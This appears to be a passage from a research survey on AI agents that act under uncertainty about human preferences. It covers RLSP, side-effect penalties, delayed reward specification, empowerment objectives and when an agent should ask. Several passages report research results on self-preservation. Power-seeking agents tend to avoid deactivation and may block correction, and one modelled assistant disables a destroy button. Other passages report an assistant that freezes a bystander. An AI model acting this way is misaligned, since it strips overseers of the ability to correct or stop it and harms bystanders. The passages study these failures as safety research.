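$$P(s_0 \mid w) = \sum_{s_{-H},\, a_{-H},\, \dots,\, s_{-1},\, a_{-1}} P(s_{-H}) \prod_{t=-H}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, w)\; T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Suppose two equally short routes lead to Alice's door, and one goes through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, it survives one trip with probability 1/2 and five trips with probability 1/32. If she cares a lot, it almost certainly survives all five. An intact vase after five trips is about 32 times as likely if she cares a lot as if she doesn't care.

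RLSP looks for the weights that make the observed state most likely, by starting from a guess and repeatedly moving the weights in the direction that raises $\ln P(s_0 \mid w)$. That direction, the gradient, is a weighted average over histories $\tau$ that end in $s_0$:

$$\nabla_w \ln P(s_0 \mid w) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid s_0, w)\; \nabla_w \ln P(\tau \mid w)$$

In a world without randomness, each history contributes a simple difference:

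$$\nabla_w \ln P(\tau \mid w) = \sum_{t=-H}^{0} \phi(s_t) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=-H}^{0} \phi(s'_t)\right]$$

The first sum is the feature totals in that history. The second is the average totals Alice would produce from the same starting point if her weights were $w$. Suppose the current guess is that she is indifferent to vases. The histories that fit the observed room contain no broken vases, while an indifferent Alice would break some, so the difference is negative and the weight on broken vases goes down. The weights stop changing when the two totals match. When outcomes are random, a further term accounts for the fact that Alice could not have known which result her action would bring.

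Five actions and ten steps already allow nearly ten million sequences, so listing the histories one by one would be impractical. In a small world, dynamic programming gets the exact answer by carrying running totals forward from one step to the next.

Shah and colleagues also put a normal prior on the weights, so RLSP returns the single most probable list of weights rather than a full posterior. They tried sampling from the posterior and taking its mean, but this was slower and noisier. Neither version is risk-averse. Shah and colleagues mention two possible extensions, which are risk-averse planning with the full posterior and asking Alice about weights that conflict with what she asked for.

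The robot then plans for a mixture of the inferred weights and the specified ones:

$$w_{\text{final}} = w_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, w_{\text{spec}}$$

### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues built five gridworlds and compared RLSP with three other agents. One followed the specified reward literally, another was penalized for any feature that differed from its value in $s_0$, and the third used relative reachability with an inaction baseline. They tuned $\lambda$ for every agent that had one. They report whether each agent acted correctly under the true reward, but give no numerical scores.

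| World | Literal agent | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Toy train | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Apples | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Batteries, full reward specified | pass | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | pass |
| Batteries, only the door specified | fail | fail | fail | pass |
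| Vase far from Alice's route | fail | pass | pass | fail |

In the vase room, both penalty agents walk around the vase. One is penalized for changing the number of broken vases, and the other for making every state with an intact vase unreachable. RLSP infers a negative weight on broken vases. It also mistakenly infers a small positive weight on carpets, because most routes to Alice's door cross one.

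The next world adds a toy train that runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The agent that is penalized when features change breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is and a working one keeps changing position. Relative reachability avoids breaking the train because it can't be repaired. RLSP puts a negative weight on broken trains and none on the train's position, since assuming that Alice prefers a particular position would not help explain what the robot sees.

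The apple world has three trees and a basket, and the specified reward is zero everywhere, so the penalty agents have no reason to do anything. The basket was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. From this, the RLSP agent infers that Alice wants apples in the basket, and it picks more.

In the battery world, the train stops after ten steps unless it gets a new battery. Alice began with two batteries and can't get more. She has used one, and the train is running. When the specified reward covers only the door, the penalty agents let the train stop, because they count using a battery as damage. RLSP infers that Alice wants the train to run, and delivers the second battery. As in the omelette example, the owner wants an irreversible act, and RLSP gets this right because Alice has already used a battery herself. It also concludes that she dislikes batteries, since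 the state would look almost the same whether she wanted to get rid of them or keep the train running.

RLSP fails only when the vase stands far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken. She would not have broken it whether or not she cared about it, so its survival is hardly evidence that she cared. The inferred weight is close to zero, and the robot, whose own route passes the vase, breaks it. Similarly, papers that have survived for years in a cabinet their owner never opens may be junk.

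These worlds are tiny, and the researchers designed them to bring out the properties of their method, so the table shows how the agents reason, not how often each would succeed in a real house. Tuning $\lambda$ also makes every agent look better than it is. When Lindner, Shah and colleagues reran these worlds in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), they raised the weight on the inferred reward from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. That works only for someone who already knows that the specified reward leads to bad behaviour.

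### Not knowing when or where Alice began

In the comparison above, RLSP was given Alice's starting state. A real robot would have to guess it, so Shah and colleagues also ran RLSP with every starting state equally likely. The weight on broken vases became weaker, because in many of the possible histories Alice never came near the vase. The apple weight also shrank, since the basket might already have held an apple or two. The robot still behaved well in all of these worlds.

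It did better with the distant vase. If Alice might have started at the purple door, her shortest route could have gone through the vase, so the unbroken vase is evidence about her preferences, and the robot now avoids it. The mistaken weight on carpets also disappeared. A robot that is sure of the starting state fits its weights to the few histories that lead from there to $s_0$, so it picks up whatever those histories have in common.

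The robot also has to assume a value for $H$, the number of steps Alice has been acting. In the desk example without the paperweight, suppose the owner has a 20% chance of throwing out junk on any given day and never throws out papers that matter. After five days, the stack is about three times as likely to still be there if the papers matter as if they are junk, so $p$ again falls from 0.9 to 0.75. After twenty days, $p$ falls to 0.09. If the stack arrived this morning, $p$ stays at 0.9 and the robot shreds the stack.

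An estimate that is too long therefore makes the robot more careful with things that have survived. Shah and colleagues also found that, in their gridworlds, RLSP with too large an $H$ still learned what not to do, but was worse at learning what to do. For example, the robot infers that someone who has picked only two apples in 100 steps can't want apples very much. Performance also fell in the battery world, because the only history that fits is one in which Alice waited until step 98 to put the battery in, and no weights explain that well. With too small an $H$, the robot learned little, since one or two actions could have served almost any purpose. At worst, performance fell to that of the specified reward alone.

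### What the state of the world leaves out

RLSP needs a model of how the world works. If the robot doesn't know that dust settles on its own, it may conclude that Alice worked to make her vase dusty. RLSP also needs sensible features for the reward. Lindner and colleagues point out that an unrestricted reward function could give 1 to the exact state the robot observed and 0 to every other state, which would explain the observed state perfectly but be useless.

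Even with good features, the inferred reward tends to rate the observed state as the best one available, because the robot assumes that Alice was working towards it. Shah calls this "status quo bias" in the doctoral dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. If Alice asks a robot to tidy a messy room, the inferred reward favours the mess. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose room is a mess only because he is too busy to clean it. The same bias can arise at the desk, where the robot observes papers on the desktop but the owner wants them gone.

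Adding the two rewards leaves the choice of $\lambda$ to settle any conflict between them, which is hardly principled. Shah and colleagues tried instead to centre the prior on Alice's weights at the specified reward. That prior is wrong in a predictable way, although the method looks more Bayesian. People ask a robot for things they have not already arranged, so the weights that explain the present state should differ from the weights in the request. The two approaches performed about equally well, with addition perhaps slightly more robust.

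A better remedy may be to split the inferred reward into the task Alice was pursuing, such as reaching the black door, and the conditions she kept to along the way, such as not breaking vases. The robot would drop her task, keep her conditions and add its own task. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest that watching several people with different tasks could separate the two, since most people share the conditions. The split would also address the worry, in the apples and batteries cases, that a robot might do the job it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it. None of these experiments included the split. Shah's dissertation treats the inferred reward as a prior that the robot keeps updating as it interacts with the person in an assistance game.

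In the model, Alice also plans only up to the moment the robot arrives, but a real person may be halfway through something. She might stack her papers neatly because the recycling lorry comes tomorrow, and a robot that treats the stack as her final arrangement would infer the wrong preference.

RLSP also misses preferences that people have never had to work for. We want the air to contain oxygen, but nobody put it there, and the atmosphere suits us in spite of what people do. RLSP would therefore not infer that anyone cares about the oxygen. Shah and colleagues, who raise this example, think the problem matters little for household robots but could matter a good deal for more capable systems. A side-effect penalty would at least register a large change to the atmosphere.

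Several people may also have shaped the state. In a shared office, the papers on the desk could be there because one person wouldn't let another remove them. Lindner and colleagues expect this case to need new algorithms.

Jeon and colleagues fit the state of the world into their general formula by treating it as a choice among all the states people could have brought about. Their version averages the reward equally over every history that ends in the observed state. RLSP gives more weight to the histories that Alice would be likely to produce if she had the candidate reward.

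### Running the past backwards

RLSP's exact calculation visits every state, so it can't handle environments much larger than a gridworld. Lindner and colleagues' Deep RLSP uses sampling instead. One neural network predicts which action Alice took just before the present state, and another predicts the state she took it from. The method alternates between them to build a plausible past one step at a time. It then simulates forward from the start of that past, using the policy for the current weights, and compares the feature totals of the two trajectories. A third network, trained on random behaviour, supplies the features.

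They tested it on simulated robots. In each test they trained a policy on the true reward, took a state from one of its runs, and gave Deep RLSP that state alone. They compared it with a much simpler method, which rewards the robot for having features like those of the observed state and ignores the past. The figures are average true reward over three runs:

| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Matching the state's features |
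|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running forward | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Cheetah running backward | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| Hopper, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |

The simple method does best on running and hopping. A state in this simulator includes the speed of each joint, so one snapshot of a running cheetah nearly specifies the running behavior. The pendulum result for Deep RLSP has a standard error of 299, which suggests that only one run in three worked.

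Simulating the past helped more with skills that a single state doesn't fully specify. From one state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance, though it sometimes fell over, while the simple method learned nothing similar. The researchers judged this from videos. In the gridworlds of the 2019 paper, Deep RLSP with hand-written features behaved like the exact algorithm, while the simple method broke the vase and inferred that the robot should save batteries.

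Errors in the learned networks build up with each backward step, which limited how far back the method could go. Results at 30 steps were worse than at 10. The inferred rewards were also fragile. A new policy trained hard on the reward inferred from the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips. The original purpose was to avoid side effects, but the researchers did not test this on the simulated robots, so the evidence that this kind of inference makes a robot careful still comes from gridworlds.

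Reconstructing the past from a real scene is even harder. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) describes inferring recent human actions from an ordinary colour image as "structurally underdetermined", and also uses heat and ultraviolet traces that last for seconds or minutes after someone touches a surface. Such traces could show a robot that the owner has just handled the papers, but they would not help with a vase that has stood untouched for years. However, RLSP only needs to weigh the possible pasts sensibly, not identify the true one.

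### Robots that tidy

Recent work on household robots infers preferences from scenes more directly, without simulating how the scene came about. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, asked 72 people to arrange household objects in a simulated pantry, fridge, cabinet, dresser or display shelf, six times each. A model then had to put new objects where that person would. The best model, which used a language model to combine the person's past arrangements with the present scene, matched the person's choice 59% of the time. A model that saw only the present scene did so 37% of the time, or 31% in kinds of furniture it had not trained on. The gap reflects more than the difference in evidence, because the scene-only model was also a smaller network without a language model's common sense. In nearly full scenes, the scene-only model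 did about as well as a language-model method that saw one past arrangement but not the present scene.

RLSP assumes that the observed state results from Alice's choices, but real scenes also contain accidents. Ramachandruni and Chernova report that stray placements, such as a coffee mug in the fridge, can mislead their model. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, tested this by moving one object in five, or two in ten, to the wrong place before the robot saw the room. Accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points, but the models were already right less than 40% of the time, so there was little accuracy to lose. A language model had also invented the rooms and the users' habits.

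Collin and Ayub also let the robot leave an object where it is if the user would not want it in the arrangement. The language model on its own identified 22% of these cases. A small model trained only on that user's earlier rooms identified 56%, although it was worse at placing the other objects. The owner can easily correct the mistakes in these tests, which are objects put on the wrong shelf or not put away, so a robot could do well on them and still do something irreversible, such as shredding the papers.

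## Side-effect penalties and reward uncertainty compared

A robot with a side-effect penalty and a robot with a reward posterior may both box the papers, although the penalised robot has no beliefs about what its owner wants. The relative reachability and attainable utility preservation penalties work by protecting options, and an agent that expects to learn more about its reward also protects options, so a penalty might be reward uncertainty in another form. Researchers have since derived something close to a penalty from an agent that does not yet know what people will want from it. The derivation gives the penalty's weight $\lambda$ a meaning, but it does not justify every part of the penalties in use.

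### Rewarding the ability to do the next task

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that a side effect matters because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. A robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room cannot later put flowers in it. Their agent therefore earns a bonus for the tasks it could still do:

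$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is to reach state $g_i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps in the best route from $s$ to $g_i$. Krakovna and colleagues make every state equally likely to be the next goal. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task ends in $s$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, because they treat the discount factor $\gamma$ as the probability that the task continues for another step. The weight $\beta$ sets how much future tasks count.

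A bonus for being able to return to the starting state uses the same formula, with that return as the only possible future task. If the current task requires an irreversible change, the agent loses the whole bonus, so the bonus gives it no reason to avoid other side effects.

The bonus also gives the agent a reason to interfere. In the sushi restaurant, an agent that stops the customer from eating the dish can still bring about either outcome, a full dish or an eaten one, so more future tasks remain possible. In a two-state version that Krakovna and colleagues analyze, an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ interferes unless a task that needs the later state is at least 100 times as likely as one that needs the present state.

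To prevent this, they imagine a reference agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, for the same number of steps. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached the goal, so $N_i(s)$ becomes the larger of the two agents' step counts. By default the customer eats the sushi, so the reference agent can never reach a state with a full dish, and holding the dish back earns no credit. In worlds without randomness, this version gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, so planning for an unknown next task, with this comparison to the default, leads to a penalty that researchers first proposed on intuitive grounds.

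The table gives the average number of side effects per episode in their gridworlds or, for the sushi world, the average number of interferences. In the coin worlds, the agent has to get past boxes to collect coins, and collecting a coin is irreversible.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
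| Future tasks, no default policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | too large to compute |
| Future tasks, with default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | too large to compute |
| Same, with values from a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest $\beta$ that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or 90% of it with the neural network. Unlike the earlier tests of relative reachability, this method needed no hidden score. However, the neural network was much less reliable than the exact calculation, and the worlds were very small.

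The agent has no evidence about which tasks are likely, so it protects the ability to move a box as much as the ability to use a vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the task distribution $F$ from human feedback, which would make it something like a reward posterior.

### When someone reveals the true reward later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli generalise the idea in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. The agent starts with a probability distribution over reward functions. At some random later time, a person tells it the true reward, and from then on it follows the best policy for that reward. The question is how it should act until then. The agent's actions don't affect when the message arrives, and the message changes nothing in the world.

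Suppose the message has a fixed chance $q$ of arriving at each step, so that the average wait is $1/q$ steps. This assumes as little as possible beyond the average wait. Because the chance is fixed, the agent never has to track how long it has been waiting.

The agent is still uninformed after $i$ steps with probability $(1-q)^i$, and until then it can expect only the mean reward $\bar R$. The message arrives exactly at step $i$ with probability $(1-q)^{i-1}q$, and the agent can then collect $V^*_R(s_i)$, the best return available from its present state under the true reward $R$. Adding up both parts and multiplying by $1-q$, which does not change which policy is best, gives

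$$\sum_{i} \left((1-q)\gamma\right)^i \left[(1-q)\,\bar R(s_i) + q\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s_i)\right]\right]$$

apart from a constant for the starting state. The best policy before the message is therefore the best policy for an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward

$$R'(s) = (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}_R[R(s)] + q\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s)\right]$$

and the discount factor $(1-q)\gamma$. This makes the problem much easier, since planning with hidden information is intractable in general, while ordinary planning is not.

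The first part of $R'$ corresponds to mean-reward planning, and the second gives options their value. If the message never comes, $q$ is 0 and only the mean reward is left. In the desk example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the owner has a 10% chance each day of telling the robot whether the papers matter. The robot then shreds today only if $p$ is above 0.924. The threshold is 0.88 if there is no chance of an answer, and 0.967 if an answer is certain to come tomorrow.

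Krakovna and colleagues' bonus is approximately the special case in which each possible reward function gives reward for reaching a single state, and all are equally likely.

### The penalty form and its weight

The same problem can take the form of a penalty. Let $s_i^{\varnothing}$ be the state that a default policy would have reached by step $i$. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli show that a policy is best for the game if it is best for

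$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{q}{1-q}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s_i^{\varnothing})\right] - V^*_R(s_i)\right]$$

with the same discount factor as before. The mean reward takes the place of the specified reward, and the agent pays for whatever it has lost in ability to pursue the rewards that may turn out to be true.

The weight is $\lambda = q/(1-q)$, so it is larger when the agent expects the message sooner. If the average wait is ten steps, $\lambda$ is 0.11, and if it is two steps, $\lambda$ is 1. In the game, the spread of the distribution over rewards represents the designer's doubt about her reward, which Turner and colleagues' looser reading tied to $\lambda$. An agent that is certain of the reward acts the same at any $\lambda$, because its best policy is the same before and after the message. The usual penalties, however, restrain an agent with a perfect reward just as much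 as one with a bad reward.

Naiff and Goel point out that the main penalties share one form,

$$\sum_{r} w_r\, f\left(V_r(s') - V_r(s)\right)$$

where $s'$ is the baseline state, $w_r$ is the weight on each reward function $r$, and $f$ decides how to treat gains and losses. For relative reachability, $f$ keeps only losses. For attainable utility preservation, it takes the absolute value. The game settles two of these choices. Each $w_r$ is the probability that $r$ is the true reward, and $f$ leaves the difference as it is, so a gain under one reward can make up for a loss under another. It provides no argument for taking the absolute value or ignoring gains.

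The game also gives no reason to prefer any particular baseline. The baseline term does not depend on what the agent does, so subtracting it from every policy's score does not change their ranking. Krakovna and colleagues' default policy does change behaviour, because they apply it inside the calculation for each future task. Without it, an agent that considers all states equally likely goals would keep the customer from eating the sushi. A better distribution over rewards might also solve the problem. If the agent thought people probably wanted the customer to eat, the mean reward for leaving the dish alone would be higher.

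Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge that they have not derived any existing penalty as a solution to the game, and they call the choice of baseline and of $f$ "more of an art than a science". They add that designers will also find it hard to specify the distribution over rewards.

### Two gridworld tests

They also graded agents with the game. An agent acts for ten steps and then learns the true reward. Its score is the true reward it collected in those steps plus the discounted best return still available to it. They compared an agent that follows its specified reward literally with one that uses attainable utility preservation, with $\lambda = 0.01$ and 20 random auxiliary rewards. They reused the crate and person worlds from the earlier tests of that penalty. The table shows how much higher the penalised agent scored than the literal agent.

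| True reward | Crate | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random rewards: share where the penalised agent did better | 78% | 49% |
| Same: mean lead | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Same: median lead | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| 1 for being at the goal, −2 for the side effect: lead | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of that reward: lead | −2 | −20 |

With $\gamma = 0.996$ and random rewards between 0 and 1, no score can exceed 250, so a mean lead of 15.59 is modest but real. In the person world, the penalty made no difference for the typical random reward, and the positive mean comes from a few large leads. The researchers say they do not know why the two worlds differ. A random reward places no special value on an unhurt person, so this part of the test may be a poor measure of the harm people care about.

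The leads of 472 and 495 are weak evidence, because the method's designers built it to pass exactly these cases. The last row is more informative. The penalised agent lost little even when the true reward was the reverse of what its designer would have wanted, as one would hope from an agent that keeps its options open.

The tests do not show that attainable utility preservation solves the game. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli did not compare it with the policy that their theorem identifies as best, and because the message always came at step ten, they did not test whether $\lambda$ should depend on the expected wait. They also tried a version without the absolute value. Its formula, as printed, penalises the agent for gaining ability and rewards it for losing ability, the opposite of what the game implies. This version produced the same policies as the one with the absolute value in both worlds,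 so these worlds seem too simple to show which treatment of gains and losses is right.

### Whose options the agent keeps

The quantity $V^*_R(s)$ measures what the agent can achieve, not what its owner can. The robot at the desk could lock the papers in a cupboard and keep the only key. It could still shred them or hand them back, depending on which reward turned out to be true, so it would lose nothing under the formula, but the owner could no longer get at her own papers.

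Shutdown is the more serious case. A robot that is switched off can achieve very little under most rewards, so a bonus for what it can achieve partly rewards it for staying on. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that, under fairly broad conditions, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and avoids deactivation. So when an agent averages over many reward functions, many of them will favour staying on.

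In the off-switch game, an uncertain robot lets a person stop it because it learns from her decision that its action was bad. The delayed-specification game does not model this choice, because the person can only announce the reward and the announcement always reaches the agent. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that, in a shared environment, an agent protecting its own power might prevent people from correcting it or wander too far away for them to reach.

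Turner and colleagues included the absolute value in attainable utility preservation to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch, which deals with part of this problem. The game therefore does not justify the part of the penalty that makes the agent easier to switch off. Neither of the 2022 test worlds has an off switch.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving the agent separate goals in strict order of priority. Preserving the human's access to the off switch ranks above the task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh it. The paper also proves that responsiveness to human control and expected benefit to humans are logically independent, so an assistant can always accept correction and still do more harm than good on average.

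### Preserving the human's options

Other researchers have the agent protect what a person can do. Much of this work uses empowerment, a measure of how strongly someone's actions influence what happens later. Formally, empowerment is the mutual information between the person's actions and future states, which is how much an observer learns about those states from knowing the actions.

Suppose the robot boxes the papers and the owner decides tomorrow whether to shred them. If she is equally likely to do either, her choice carries one bit of information about what happens to the papers. If she would shred them 90% of the time, it carries 0.47 bits. Once the robot has shredded them, her choice makes no difference and carries zero bits. A robot that maximised only this quantity would box the papers at any $p$ short of certainty, without knowing what they were worth.

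*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that an assistant that maximises the human's empowerment over a long horizon raises a lower bound on the reward she achieves, averaged over the rewards she might have. The proof assumes that those rewards are spread evenly over everything she could want, that she is Boltzmann rational, and that she can eventually reach any state. The last assumption fits badly with irreversible actions, which put some states permanently out of reach. The bound is also an average over possible rewards, so it need not hold for the owner of these papers.

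In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to coding assistants. They use a language model to judge how predictable each continuation of a human-written program is, then train the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the person has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The method does not infer a reward, but it still relies on uncertainty about the person, since the assistant stops where the language model cannot predict what she would write next. A programmer can delete a bad suggestion, so the study measured usefulness rather than protection against irreversible harm.

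Protecting one person's options can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 random five-by-five gridworlds and counted how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random. Depending on what the assistant could do, this happened in 27% to 56% of the worlds when it maximised the user's empowerment, and in 49% to 96% when it inferred and pursued the user's goal. The 96% came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps, which they did whenever the bystander moved near the user.

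In 106 worlds where the assistant had disempowered the bystander, Yang and colleagues gave the user's and the bystander's empowerment equal weight. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these worlds and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. In the desk example, a robot that protects every option its owner has could still throw out a colleague's papers.

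Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine the power of many people in a way that favours those who have least. For one person, they measure power as

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^2$$

where $C_g(s)$ is the discounted probability that she attains goal $g$ from state $s$, given a model of how she behaves, including her mistakes. The goals are ones she might have, and the robot forms no beliefs about which she does have. At one setting of their inequality parameter, no gain for three other people can make up for taking away someone's last bit of choice.

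This robot asks before it does something irreversible, because the human's order may be a mistake. If she makes a mistake 10% of the time and her discount factor is 0.99, the robot asks her to confirm once and then obeys, since a robot that never obeyed would prevent her from achieving some of her goals. The robot can therefore carry out an irreversible act she wants without estimating how much she wants it.

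But the robot resists some kinds of control. Heitzig and Potham show that in their model it usually lets a person pause it, but for most parameter values it disables a button that would destroy it, because she would permanently lose its help. It could also gain more power than she does without aiming to, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. These results come from small theoretical models, and Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested the objective in large environments or with real people.

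They also suggest a middle ground with assistance games, in which the robot weights each goal by its current belief that she has it. Suppose the robot at the desk believes with probability $p$ that she wants the papers shredded and otherwise that she wants them kept. Shredding a boxed stack would take her one extra step, and the discount factor is 0.9. Without the weights, boxing always scores higher. With them, boxing scores $0.81p + (1-p)$ inside the logarithm and shredding scores $p$, so the robot shreds once $p$ exceeds 0.84. Its choice now depends on the evidence about her goal, but the threshold would be 0.84 even if the papers were worth a fortune, because each goal is either attained or not.

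Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that the less certain a system is of a person's preferences, the more it should do to preserve her future options. They also argue that the system helps shape those preferences, so what she later says she wants may partly reflect what the system has already done. They offer this as a way to think about alignment and do not test it.

### The approaches side by side

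The table lists what each approach needs and how it tends to fail. Designers can combine the approaches, for example by using a posterior to choose the rewards in a penalty.

| Approach | Information it needs | Response to new evidence | Irreversible act the owner wants | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design with risk-averse planning | The written reward and the environment the designer had in mind | Updates when she writes or compares more rewards | Refuses if a bad reward remains plausible enough | Avoids harmless or valuable things because they are unfamiliar |
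| Assistance game | A prior over rewards and a model of how the person behaves | Updates as it acts, and may ask | Acts once the evidence favours it enough | Misreads the person's signals |
| Inference from the state of the world | A model of how the place changes and how long people have shaped it | Updates on the scene it finds | Acts if people's past choices show they want it | Mistakes a mess for a preference, or misses what nobody had to protect |
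| Side-effect penalty | A baseline, a measure of change and a weight | None, unless the designer changes the weight | Acts if the specified reward outweighs the penalty | Blocks wanted changes or permits harmful ones |
| Future tasks or delayed specification | A distribution over later rewards and the chance of learning the true one | Switches to the true reward when it learns it | Waits if the option is worth more than acting now | Protects its own options instead of the owner's |
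| Preserving the human's options | A model of what the person can do, and in some versions her possible goals | Little, unless it weights her goals by its beliefs | Acts when she orders it, perhaps after confirmation | Ignores stakes, harms bystanders or resists permanent shutdown |

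## How caution fades as the agent becomes confident

Some agents keep their options open in case they are wrong about the reward. As evidence builds up, they become less likely to be wrong, so waiting and asking are worth less. A risk-averse agent also becomes less cautious, because evidence lowers the probability of the bad rewards. How long the caution lasts depends on the planning rule and on whether the agent gets any evidence about what it is unsure of.

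Suppose the robot at the desk starts at $p = 0.5$ and then sees a series of independent signals, such as the owner dropping a similar page in the recycling bin. Each signal is right 80% of the time, so a signal for junk is four times as likely if the papers are junk as if they matter, and it multiplies the odds of junk by four. In the table, every signal points to junk. As before, boxing is worth 4 to a robot that expects no more news. A robot that knows the owner will tell it the truth tomorrow can box the papers now and shred them tomorrow if they are junk.

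| Signals for junk | $p$ | Shredding today, on average | Boxing and waiting for the owner | Shredding today, worst 5% of the posterior | Robots that shred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −15 | 6.5 | −40 | none |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 8.0 | −40 | none |
| 2 | 0.941 | 7.1 | 8.7 | −40 | mean-reward |
| 3 | 0.985 | 9.2 | 8.9 | −5.4 | also the one expecting an answer |
| 4 | 0.996 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 6.1 | also the CVaR planner |

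A robot that plans for the true worst case never shreds, because no finite number of signals takes $p$ to 1. The other three differ by only one or two in the number of signals they require. A signal that the papers matter cancels one that they are junk, so only the lead counts. If the papers matter and the signals keep coming, the lead for junk reaches two at some point in 6.3% of cases, three in 1.6% and four in 0.4%. Each extra signal that a robot requires therefore makes it four times less likely to shred papers that matter.

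Cohen's pessimistic agent loses its caution more abruptly. It takes the most probable hypotheses until they cover a fixed share of its posterior, then plans for the worst of them. If the share is 95%, both rewards are still in the set after two signals, and the robot boxes the papers. After the third signal, the junk reward alone covers 98.5%, so the robot ignores the −40 and shreds. With a share of 99%, this happens after the fourth. Cohen proves more generally that if the agent's hypotheses include the truth, every hypothesis in the set eventually predicts nearly the same observations as the truth, so planning for the worst of them hardly differs from planning for the truth.

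### What a question is worth

Once the robot would shred if it could not ask the owner, a truthful answer from her is worth $44(1-p)$, the expected loss it would prevent. This value is 2.6 after two signals, 0.68 after three and 0.17 after four. If interrupting her reduces the reward by 1, the robot asks after two signals but not after three.

Most actions have a range of possible values instead of two. Let $U$ be how much better an action is than doing nothing, and suppose the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with a mean $m$ above 0 and a standard deviation $s$. If the robot acts at once, it expects $m$. If it defers to a rational person, she blocks the action whenever $U$ is negative, so the gain from deferring is the average loss she prevents. Write $U = m + sZ$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable with density $\phi$ and cumulative distribution $\Phi$. $U$ is negative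 when $Z$ is below $-m/s$, so the gain is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{-m/s} (-m - sz)\,\phi(z)\,dz = s\left[\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right) - \frac{m}{s}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right)\right]$$

*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) uses the same function to work out which experiment a laboratory should run next. With $m = 1$, the formula gives:

| Spread $s$ | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from deferring |
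|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

The gain from asking never reaches zero, so the off-switch theorem holds in every row, but as $s$ falls, even a small penalty for asking soon exceeds the gain. If the penalty is 0.01, a hundredth of the action's average value, the robot stops asking once $s$ falls below 0.58, when there is still a 4% chance that the action is harmful.

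This decline is fast because the normal distribution has thin tails. If the robot also kept a one-in-10,000 probability of a loss of 1,000, asking would be worth at least 0.1, however small $s$ became. A designer who fears a rare disaster therefore has to include it in the prior, and the resulting caution lasts only until evidence makes the disaster less probable.

Some recent assistants based on language models decide whether to ask the user a question by estimating its value. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes REVOIR, which keeps a belief about what the user meant and compares the value of asking with the value of acting. REVOIR counts the user's ability to correct a mistake afterwards in favour of acting, so it has more reason to ask before an action that can't be corrected. *Value of Information* (2026), by Dong, Hu and colleagues,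 describes a method that weighs the expected gain from a question against the user's effort in answering it. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. Both assistants should ask less as they become surer of what the user wants, which suits the user if the assistants' confidence is accurate.

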